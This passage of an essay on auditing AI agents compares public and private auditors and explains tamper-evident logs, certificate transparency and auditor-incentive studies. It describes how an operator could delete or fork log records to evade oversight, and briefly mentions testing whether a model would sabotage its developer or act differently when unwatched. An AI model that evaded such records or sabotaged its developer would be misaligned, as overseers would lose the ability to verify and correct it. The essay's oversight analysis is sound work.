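4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's arrangement resembles the internal audit team that reports to the board, with an outside auditor added. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A company that withheld records from its auditor would break a promise rather than a law. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the government has left auditing to the companies, and even California and Illinois, which have legislated,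 rely on private auditors.

### What the state might want to hide

A public body takes no fees from the companies it audits, but the government that pays for it has interests of its own, including economic ones. Governments want AI companies to invest and to beat foreign rivals, and an alarming report could hinder both. The European Commission describes one adviser's work at the AI Office as covering innovation and adoption as well as model testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration once had the same problem. It had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as police it until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote it after a fatal crash in Florida.

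The state is also a customer of AI companies. Transformer relays reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A government might go easy on a supplier it depends on, or use demands for records to punish one it has quarrelled with. A company in Anthropic's position could reasonably fear such punishment. A public auditor therefore needs limits on what it may demand, and a court that can enforce them.

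Secrecy makes these conflicts harder to detect. A government can classify a record for decades by saying that publishing it would help an enemy, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the true reason. They have the same problem with an AI company's redactions.

Officials may also have missed a warning. The NTSB found that Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused trouble for at least ten years, that the FAA had accepted corrective actions that didn't work, and that the FAA's poor oversight contributed to the Alaska accident. If the FAA had investigated alone, it would have had to report its own failures. The NTSB's findings are good evidence that one public body can expose another's failures, at least when the two don't answer to the same officials.

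### The CIA's interrogation tapes

The Central Intelligence Agency destroyed evidence even though inspectors, courts and Congress had some authority over it. In 2002 its officers videotaped interrogations of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, at a secret prison in Thailand. Some of the 92 tapes showed the agency's harshest methods, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning.

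The CIA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed the tapes in 2003, before anyone ordered their destruction. His staff found that 11 were blank and that a 21-hour period, including two waterboarding sessions, was missing.

The national commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had also asked for information about interrogations, but the agency didn't tell it about the tapes. In a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal judge had ordered the government in 2004 to produce or identify records on the treatment of prisoners.

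In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, ordered the destruction of the tapes. His chief of staff, Gina Haspel, drafted the cable, and officers in Thailand carried it out. Rodriguez said he wanted to protect the interrogators, whose faces were visible, from reprisals, and that agency lawyers had told him he had the authority. But according to an internal email from the time, released in 2010, he argued that destroying the tapes would cause far less trouble than letting the public see them.

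The public learned of the destruction only in December 2007. The Justice Department then appointed a prosecutor, John Durham, to investigate it. In November 2010 the department announced, without a detailed explanation, that he would not charge CIA personnel over the destruction. In 2011 Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, reviewed staff conduct. He found that Rodriguez had gone ahead despite knowing that White House lawyers and the CIA's director opposed the destruction or had reservations about it. Rodriguez, who had already retired, received a letter of reprimand. Morell cleared Haspel, who became the agency's director in 2018. The judge in the lawsuit declined to hold the CIA in contempt, but ordered the government to pay some of the other side's legal costs.

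Rodriguez's reported prediction was roughly right, since nobody went to prison and nobody outside government saw the tapes. The CIA had the only copies. The officials who decided whether to prosecute worked for the same government that releasing the tapes would have harmed.

Officers had described the interrogations in written cables, which survived the destruction of the tapes. The loss of the tapes prompted the Senate's intelligence committee to investigate, and it used the cables and other CIA documents for a long and damning study, whose summary it published in 2014. An intelligence agency has more to hide than most public bodies, and far more power to hide it, so we can infer little from this case about how often a safety investigator would destroy evidence. But the case does show that a public body can destroy embarrassing evidence even when it has several overseers.

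### When a government department pays the forged invoice

Suppose a health ministry uses the purchasing agent and pays the $400,000 from public funds. The ministry takes the place of the audited company, and a public body runs the governance layer.

If that operator is a unit of the ministry, the same minister is responsible for both the payment and the ignored alerts. A national audit office that reports to parliament would be better, because the minister can't dismiss its head. But if the audit office ran the system, its own reviewers would have typed "known supplier", and it would be investigating itself. In US air safety, the FAA supervises and the NTSB investigates, which avoids this problem. The ministry needs the same division, with one body checking payments every day and a separate one taking custody of the records after a serious failure.

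On the day the ministry discovers the forgery, it would have to freeze the agent's log, the email and the spending limit. The audit office would have to freeze its alerts and notes. The investigator would copy everything to its own servers and send its report to parliament. The agent's developer would take part as a party to the investigation.

The budget papers would be the hardest for an investigator to get. The finance ministry may have refused the audit office's request for more reviewers, and it may also decide the investigator's budget. The investigator would need a legal right to see the ministry's papers, and a budget that the ministry couldn't cut the following year.

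Even this arrangement could fail if the log were kept secret. If the ministry bought vaccines for the armed forces through the same agent, it might classify the whole log. The supplier could then struggle to use the log in court, and parliament might see only a summary.

European law offers limited outside help here. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists law enforcement, border management and the courts among the uses outside the AI Office's exclusive authority. National authorities are largely responsible for supervising such uses, so a state's own officials check many of its most sensitive systems.

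The agent's developer may hold another copy of the log on servers the ministry can't access. If the log proves that the ministry set the spending limit too high, the developer has a good reason to keep it. But the developer also wants the ministry's next contract, so it may not offer the copy unless someone demands it.

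## A shared log that no single operator controls

Whoever keeps a log can usually rewrite it, whether that is the audited company, a hired firm or a ministry. A shared log still has an operator, but outside parties hold proof of what it contained, so they can detect later changes. A company, an audit firm, a nonprofit or a public body could run one.

A shared log commits the operator to its records before it knows which ones will hurt it. In the invoice case, the operator has no reason to delete the note "known supplier" on the day a reviewer types it, but it does four months later, when the accountants discover the forgery. If outsiders have held a fingerprint of the note since the first day, the operator's honesty matters much less. The outsiders don't have to read the records, so the manufacturer's prices and bank details stay private.

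Such fingerprints would also have helped in the Horizon cases. A subpostmaster with a fingerprint of each evening's accounts could have shown a court that the data had changed since, whatever the Post Office said about Fujitsu's access.

### How the log works

Four records from the invoice case are enough to show the method. The hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Record | Content | Hash |
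|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email with the $400,000 invoice arrives | 8c1f |
| 2 | Alert: the supplier's bank details changed two days ago | 27be |
| 3 | A reviewer closes the alert with the note "known supplier" | d04a |
| 4 | The agent sends the payment order | 61e9 |

1. The operator computes a hash of each record. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.
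2. The operator chains the records by including in each one the hash of the record before it. Record 4 contains d04a. If someone edits record 3, its hash no longer matches the one in record 4.
3. The operator builds a Merkle tree, which makes a long log quick to check. It hashes the first two hashes together to get 5a90 and the last two to get b3c7, then hashes those results together to get f218. This final value is the root. A change to any record changes the root.
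4. The operator signs the root, the number of records and the time with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, so the operator can't plausibly deny it later.
5. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log without revealing the others. For record 3, the proof consists of 61e9 and 5a90. The manufacturer hashes its copy of record 3 to get d04a, combines that with 61e9 to get b3c7, and combines 5a90 with b3c7 to get f218. This matches the signed root, so record 3 is in the log.
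6. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the operator had already signed the root 5a90 when the log held just records 1 and 2. It now supplies b3c7. Anyone can combine the two, get f218, and conclude that the longer log still begins with the same two records.
7. A witness, which is an outside party, receives each signed root. It asks for a consistency proof from the last root it accepted. If the proof works, the witness signs the new root as well and keeps a copy.

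Doubling the length of the log adds only about one hash to an inclusion proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

### The operator deletes record 3

Suppose the accountants start asking questions and the operator deletes the reviewer's note.

With no witness, the deletion works. Record 4 still contains d04a, the hash of a record that has disappeared, so a careless deletion would be easy to spot. But the operator has the software and the signing key. It rewrites record 4 to contain 27be, the hash of record 2, builds a new tree from the three remaining records and signs the new root. The shorter log passes every test. If the manufacturer asks for proof that the payment order is in it, the operator can supply a valid one. (A thorough operator would remove the alert in the same way.)

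Suppose the manufacturer's insurer is a witness and accepted the root f218 for four records on the day of the payment. The operator then presents a log of three records. It could add a harmless entry to bring the count back to four, but it would still need a consistency proof from f218 to its new root. It can't produce that proof for a log without record 3 unless it finds another record with the same hash.

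The insurer now knows that the log no longer matches what the operator signed, and it can show a court the operator's signature. But it doesn't know which record changed, and it can't restore the note. If the manufacturer kept a copy of record 3 with its inclusion proof, the manufacturer can show which record changed and supply the original note.

A witness protects only the records covered by the roots it has received. If the operator sends a root once a day, it can still delete a note that a reviewer regrets before sending the next root. It could also keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show one to the insurer and the other to the manufacturer. The two companies would find out only by comparing roots. This is a reason to have several witnesses and to reject any root they haven't signed.

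The choice of witness also matters. The manufacturer would watch the reviewers' notes closely, but it would be a poor witness for its own spending limit. The supplier or the bank has less reason to ignore either.

### What the proofs cannot establish

A log can pass every test and still lack the most important event. Suppose the reviewer had phoned a supervisor to ask whether to check the new bank details, and the supervisor had said not to bother. If nobody recorded the call, the log's hashes would still be valid.

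A log can be protected against tampering and still be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that seals the record of an agent's run so that outsiders can check it. In tests, the software rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected call to models and tools. But across ten scenarios it captured only about 65% of the expected evidence, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

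A hash also cannot show that a record was true when someone made it. The reviewer could have typed "supplier confirmed by telephone" without calling anyone, and the log would have kept the false entry unchanged. An operator can lie on a larger scale. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

A hash may also outlast the content it was made from, and nobody can reconstruct the content from the hash. If a witness had held hashes of the CIA's interrogation tapes, it could have authenticated a copy that surfaced later, but it could not have shown anyone what happened during the interrogations. Designers often put only hashes in the log to protect private information. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agents' logs, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records. The forged invoice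 would therefore have to survive in another system, and privacy law may require that system's owner to delete parts of the invoice.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that even if a log is complete, its operator could return only ten records when twenty match a request, and each of the ten would pass every test. An investigator can avoid this by downloading the whole log, which may be expensive, or by requiring parties to file the same records in several logs and searching them all. The operator could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least expose the operator if a missing record turned up.

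### Ways to make a gap visible

The most promising remedy is for each party to an event to keep its own record. Kühlewind and Birkholz only partly trust the store of audit records in their design, so an auditor checks it against the records of the services that the agent used. Figuera's protocol, Sello, relies on those services entirely:

1. The agent sends a request to a service, such as a payment order to a bank.
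2. The service signs a receipt describing what it received and how it responded.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log with witnesses.

Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the bank's key, so neither can forge the receipt. If the two sides' records disagree, an investigator can start with the entries that differ. The bank and the agent's host could still collude to produce a false receipt that looks genuine.

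In the invoice case, the bank and the email provider could both supply receipts. But counterparties can record only what reaches them, and no outside service received the budget papers or was involved when the reviewer typed "known supplier". The evidence that would most embarrass the operator arose inside its own office, so counterparties would have no record of it.

Sequence numbers help with some of these internal records. If the log contains alerts 1,041 and 1,043, somebody has to explain what happened to 1,042. Sharif's draft recommends that the last record of each session state how many records there were. If the recorder crashes, the agent must insert an entry marking the gap when it resumes. Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that was never numbered, so it is better for another party to issue them. For example, the manufacturer could number every invoice it sends for checking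 and expect a result for each.

The operator could also sign regular statements that nothing happened, such as "no reviewer closed an alert between two and three o'clock". A missing statement would then suggest that the recorder was off. A court or regulator can punish a false signed statement more easily than a gap, although somebody would still need other evidence to show that it was false. Figuera sketches a version in which designated services issue regular receipts, but the protocol doesn't include it yet.

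Hardware can provide some evidence that the operator left the recorder on. In remote attestation, a protected part of a computer measures the program that is running and signs the result. An outsider can then compare the measurement with that of the published recording software. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) suggest using attestation on the gateway that every agent action must pass through, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They haven't built this, and they warn that someone could steal the attestation key or an agent could act outside the protected area.

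None of these measures brings back lost content, so somebody besides the operator needs a copy. Encrypting that copy protects business secrets, but if only the operator has the keys, it can destroy the keys and make the records unreadable.

### DigiNotar and certificate transparency

The web has used shared logs for more than a decade. A web certificate assures a browser that it has reached the real google.com and not an impostor. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, known as certificate authorities. Before the logs existed, one of these companies could issue a certificate for somebody else's website and the owner might never find out.

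In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but didn't tell the public. The attack became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. The security firm Fox-IT later found that DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the servers the intruder had broken into. Someone had tampered with the logs, so investigators couldn't rely on the absence of suspicious entries. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

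Google's engineers responded with certificate transparency, which uses public tamper-evident logs where website owners can look for certificates issued in their name. A log gives the issuer a signed receipt for each certificate. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate that embeds these receipts to have them from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. At least two organisations must run those logs. Without the receipts, the certificate doesn't work in Chrome.

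This rule deals with completeness in a way that no mathematical proof can. A dishonest issuer can still create an unlogged certificate, but can't use it to deceive people using an up-to-date copy of Chrome. According to DigiCert, a large issuer, Google later required issuers to log every certificate by 15 June 2026, even those not intended for use in Chrome.

Issuers run many of the logs themselves. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 post about which logs issuers use, mentions logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, all of which also issue certificates. Issuers have the necessary staff and equipment, and a reason to run logs, since their own certificates won't work without a receipt from one. Some also let competitors use their logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* says that any publicly trusted issuer may submit certificates to its logs.

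An issuer's own log is weak evidence against that issuer, so it matters that a second organisation also logs the certificate. Sectigo, for example, pairs one of its own logs with one of Google's, so it would need Google's help to hide a certificate after using it.

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires each new log operator to declare that it is independent of the existing ones. Before and after accepting a log, Google tests whether it only grows and looks the same from every point of view. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, says Chrome's team requires 99% availability and aims to respond to incidents within 24 hours. Outsiders also check the logs. The company SSLMate keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to its owner's post *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

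No single company can rewrite these logs unnoticed, but Google still has a lot of control. It issues certificates, runs logs and makes Chrome, a leading browser from which it can drop anyone's log "at any time, and for any reason". Apple limits that power a little by keeping its own list of accepted logs. The SSLMate post describes certificates that relied on two new DigiCert logs and failed on Apple's devices, although Chrome had already accepted both logs.

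### Symantec's test certificates and a flipped bit

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certificate issuer owned by the security company Symantec, created a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. A pre-certificate is a version that the issuer submits to logs before issuing the actual certificate. Google found it through two logs, one run by Google and the other by DigiCert (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Chrome had required logging for this class of certificate only since January.

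Symantec said that its staff had created the certificate for internal testing. Its first audit found 23 such test certificates, which according to SecurityWeek covered domains owned by Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the public logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 covering real domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016. After further problems, browser makers decided in 2017 to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

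Symantec's account of its conduct had been wrong, and outsiders could show this without asking for its records. Many companies would not have looked for false certificates, but the logs worked here because Google had a strong interest in finding any issued for its own domain and the skill to search for them.

The logs can fail. In the summer of 2021 Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, noticed that the entries in a DigiCert log called Yeti 2022 no longer produced the root that DigiCert had signed. DigiCert traced the error to one wrong bit in a stored hash, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. It had already signed a root that included the error, so it couldn't repair the log without contradicting its own signature. DigiCert stopped adding certificates to the log and opened a replacement. Existing certificates kept working, partly because each carried a receipt from another log.

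Nobody accused DigiCert of misconduct, but nobody could have distinguished this accident from tampering by the mathematics alone. The operator in the invoice case might blame a faulty disk for the missing note, and a witness could prove only that the log had changed. A certificate log is also much easier to replace, because website owners already have copies of their certificates. If an agent's log contains the only copy of a reviewer's note, opening a new log won't recover it.

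### Designs for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder has been tested for tamper detection more thoroughly than the other recent designs for agents. It records eight things about each action, including what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. The approval entry includes the text shown to the human reviewer, so in the invoice case it would show whether the screen mentioned the new bank details.

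The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches of 100, each with a Merkle tree. It then publishes a root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no chosen witness has to keep it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten places in a log of 10,000 simulated events:

| Tampering | Detected by the chain alone | With Merkle batches | With published roots |
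|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed a change to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. None of the set-ups raised a false alarm. These results show that the method works against the forms of tampering the researchers chose when earlier hashes or copies survive, but not how it would fare against a skilled insider. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an operator that leaves an event out before closing a batch escapes detection.

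The overhead is small. Recording an event takes about 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and uses 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the fees. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave the newest events unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Smaller batches shorten that window but cost more to publish.

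A blockchain isn't always necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. If two companies already agree on an auditor, an ordinary public log may be simpler and cheaper. The blockchain helps most in disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral witness, such as the manufacturer and a supplier in another country.

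Other designs also need little computing time. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds for a service to create a Sello receipt and 0.28 for the owner to check one, so an owner could check a day's 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. The tests used a mock log on the same laptop, so they left out the time needed to reach a real one. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that tamper-evident recording takes 93 times as long as plain recording, but a single processor core can still handle about 44,600 events a second. An agent usually waits much longer for its model to answer than it takes to record an event.

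Even so, few products offer this protection. In June 2026 Seyedkazemi Ardebili checked the official documentation of eleven developer tools for tracing agents' work and found none that made stored records tamper-evident. NovaFabric can export its evidence for outsiders to verify with standard software, but no independent party has tried that yet.

Common standards could make such products easier to buy and compare, though for now they exist only as individual proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Kühlewind and Birkholz combine signed records, attestation and public logs, and recommend using several logs where one might be compromised. Sharif's draft specifies the format of each record in more detail, as well as when a recorder must write it. For systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the recorder must log the decision to allow a payment before the agent sends the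 money. A log written only afterwards can't prove that anyone checked the payment in time.

Sharif also recommends having a component separate from the agent write the records, because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is too optimistic because the operator in the invoice case is separate from the agent and still has a reason to discard its reviewers' notes. The draft makes signatures optional and only recommends keeping a session's final hash in another system. An operator that skipped both could rewrite its log as easily as the one that deleted record 3.

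Figuera admits that no service has adopted Sello and that services currently have little reason to. Logging web certificates needed a browser that refused certificates without receipts. A bank could do the same for agents by refusing any payment above $50,000 without receipts from two logs for the required checks. If an operator's recorder was off, the bank would refuse its client's large payments, and the client would complain the same day.

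## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Bank receipts can prove that the agent sent $400,000 to the forger, but someone still has to judge whether the operator's reviewers did their job badly, or whether the manufacturer set the spending limit too high. People disagree about how much it matters who hires and pays that person.

Some people expect auditors to stay honest whoever employs them, because they have professional duties and, as DeAngelo argued, a reputation worth more than one client's fee. Others expect auditors to please whoever can hire them again, often without noticing. Scandals alone can't show which view is right. A fair test would change only who hires the auditor, then compare the auditor's report with an independent measurement. An experiment in India came close to this.

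### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to measure its waste water and chimney gases on three visits and report to the state's pollution board. Some of the safeguards were stricter on paper than California's new rules for AI auditors. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

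The prices plants paid for audits suggested that few auditors did the work properly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees.

Together with the pollution board, they changed the rules for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under the new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

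1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot.
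4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning their auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

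| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% were above it. Auditors most often reported a figure just below the limit, which made the plant legal without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but a remaining cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that some continued.

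Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported compliance less often for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them, so honest firms volunteering for the scheme can't explain the improvement. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own reports with the back-checks, the results also suggested an improvement, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance.

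About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty comparison plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the board was unlikely to punish smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. Honest audits may therefore change little in countries whose AI institutes have no penalty to impose.

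### Why the result can't be credited to payment

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package of changes, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. To find the effect of the central pool alone, the researchers would have needed another group of plants that chose their own auditors and faced no back-checks, with only the source of the money changed. They had too few plants for that. "Payment" here also covers who paid, how much, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

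Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new rules. When the bonus for accuracy began, the pollution auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the start date wasn't chosen at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients. This suggests that fear of a second visit makes auditors more accurate even when the client still pays them.

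A larger fee would probably have done little without the checks, because auditors could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, they can pick lenient ones even when a central pool pays the fees, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. So people who want AI companies to pay evaluators through a central pool can't cite the 80% fall as evidence that the pool would work on its own.

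### Using the same rules for AI audits

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted the assigned work than the scheme could use. Few organisations can examine the most powerful AI models, and each has its own speciality. If a state chose at random among four evaluators, it might send experts on biological weapons to study how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being watched. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. These would suit AI developers, but would also give the auditor and the client more time to become friends.

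Back-checks deter less when there are few audits to check. Suppose an auditor files false reports on ten plants, and each report has a 20% chance of a back-check. The chance that the auditor escapes every check is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An AI auditor that files false reports on three clients would escape 51% of the time. With so few audits, the state could have a second team check all of them, though this would be expensive.

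Deciding what the second team should measure is harder. Two colleges that sample the same chimney should get similar figures, but two evaluators who ask whether a model would sabotage its developer may use different tests and disagree, and nobody can say for certain who is right. A bonus for matching the other team would then reward evaluators for copying each other or being cautious.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that would help with part of this. Whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could add twenty uninvestigated alerts, all marked "known supplier", to a copy of the operator's log and pay the auditor according to how many it found. The regulator would then know what the audit should find, but only for faults that somebody has already thought of. A Gujarat-style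 scheme could therefore work well for checking whether a person approved every payment above $50,000, but much less well for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

The experiment also measured only what auditors reported. It didn't test whether an auditor would keep a record that proved its own mistake.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, so it depends more on judgement than a pollution reading does. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival S&P followed in July 1974.

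*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used those four years as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

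The rise averaged about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is what one would expect if S&P wanted to please its new customers.

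But the higher ratings may also have been better. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), the accounting scholar Samuel Bonsall studied the same switches and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. He argues that the higher ratings contained more information. The findings disagree partly because they rest on different measures. Comparing S&P with Moody's shows that S&P's ratings changed, but judging which agency had been right before requires data on which companies defaulted.

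Other research on defaults found signs of leniency. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but didn't default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings would justify. This apparent leniency is closer to the familiarity threat in the accountants' code than to the effect of a fee.

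Making someone else pay doesn't reliably help either. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can want flattering ratings too. Rules often limit how many risky bonds an institution may hold, so an investor who wants the higher interest on a risky bond benefits if an agency calls it safe. Fazeli's 2020 draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest.

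A rating agency's owners may matter too. Two large shareholders owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) reports that Moody's rated the companies in which those shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did.

The bond studies therefore give weaker support for changing who pays than the Gujarat study gives for changing the whole package. The researchers who funded the Gujarat audits didn't care whether any particular plant was clean. An insurer, donor or government that pays for an AI audit may well care about the result, so having one of them pay instead of the developer could replace one bias with another.

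### The ratings before 2008

The agencies faced a harder test when banks began selling securities built from thousands of home loans. These were more difficult to rate than ordinary corporate bonds, and relatively few banks brought the agencies a great many of them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another.

In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 later lost it. Moody's employees testified that the culture changed after the company sold shares to the public in 2000, and that managers pushed for revenue and market share until staff "looked the other way". The company's chief executive disputed that the culture had changed. A US Senate subcommittee concluded the same year that the rating agencies' dependence on fees from the banks created a conflict of interest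 and encouraged inflated ratings.

Neither inquiry could separate the effect of the fees from that of the other problems. The commission also blamed faulty computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight, and an honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team that brought in the business. Because both teams had the same employer and the same reputation to protect, closeness to the customer is a likelier explanation for the difference.

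The credit rating market looks the most like AI auditing of all these markets, because it had a few large clients, a few expert firms and products that outsiders could hardly assess. According to Penn State, the three biggest agencies issue at least 95% of all corporate bond ratings. In theory, this concentration should help keep ratings honest, because each firm has a well-known reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept the theory but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

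### Bias that auditors don't notice

Some psychologists doubt an assumption made so far, that auditors know when they are being lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes "moral seduction", a process in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms would favor a company they imagined as their client. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. No money depended on their answers. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time,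 compared with 21% for the others.

The gap is modest, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. When the auditors gave their own valuations, those working for the company again leaned in its favour, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the auditors had good reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen.

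A second experiment paid people to be accurate. It asked 112 members of the public to value a fictional company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business, but these differences in incentives had no significant effect on their private estimates.

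The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. If they had only been exaggerating for their clients' sake, they should have stopped once they were paid for accuracy. Moore and colleagues conclude that most believed their own figures, but concede that some may just have wanted to be consistent with what they had told their clients. The players also risked losing at most $3, whereas an auditor who commits fraud may lose a career.

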